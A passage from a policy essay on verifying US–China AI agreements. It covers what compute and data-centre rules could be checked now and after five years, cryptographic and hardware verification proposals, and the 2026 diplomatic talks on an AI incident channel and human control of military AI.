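Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, although they start from pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that spies and armies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They then judge what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

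| Example of an agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

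One way to verify rules for data centres would be to install special monitoring hardware in them and test confidential data in a separate data centre that both sides trust, much like Shavit's trusted cluster. This is close to what Daley calls "filterability", where monitors collect evidence of compliance without collecting secrets, and the inspected state can confirm this. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks no one has proven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

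The "yes" for data centres means that a workable method would exist, but governments might still consider it inadequate or too revealing. The five years also begin only when serious work starts. If the computation a model needs halves every eight months, one that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period would take about 5.5 × 10^23 by the end. Harack and colleagues allow for this by planning for small data centres as well as large ones, but inspectors would then have many more places to monitor.

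In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong Ting writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. This is true of some narrow claims, such as which model gave an answer, but nobody has a practical cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a large model.

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Plausible examples would be METR's work inside Anthropic, FlashProve and Shavit's chip snapshots. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements the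 US and China can both accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

This is fairly close to Daley's advice. He wants experts from several countries to test methods together before governments commit themselves to positions, and to publish how much doubt remains. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and their ideas later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, so some of the companies that inspectors would visit may be willing to help.

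The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, raises a more basic objection. NIPP (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that states compete over the chips, factories, energy and skilled people it needs. This is a good argument against expecting a chip count to measure danger the way a missile count does. It is less persuasive against declaring large training runs, since inspectors would check two of those inputs, chips and energy.

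Daley accepts that no verification system can create an interest in restraint. If the leading country expects a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to warn its rival about each new run. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a small lead would last.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks did not continue after the change of American government, mainly because the diplomats who ran them had neither technical expertise nor authority over the most advanced models. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

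The US and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they discussed AI in September during trade consultations. After a summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

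According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the US and China aimed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

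Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. At a regional summit in the city that day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

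Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

As far as public accounts show, the dialogue has not taken up verification. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Even a reporting system would take new rules, since American state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the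 attack on Hugging Face.

An incident warning is a very small declaration. The country that receives it gets a dated statement to compare with whatever it learns later, though it can't check whether the statement is complete. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information, the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Neither government is well prepared to go further. According to Asia Society's analysis, the people with authority in both countries are not the people who know how to test advanced models. The main American testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. According to the same analysis, one to two years of work should produce some technical exchanges and a few limited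 confidence-building measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse, rather than a single arms-control treaty.
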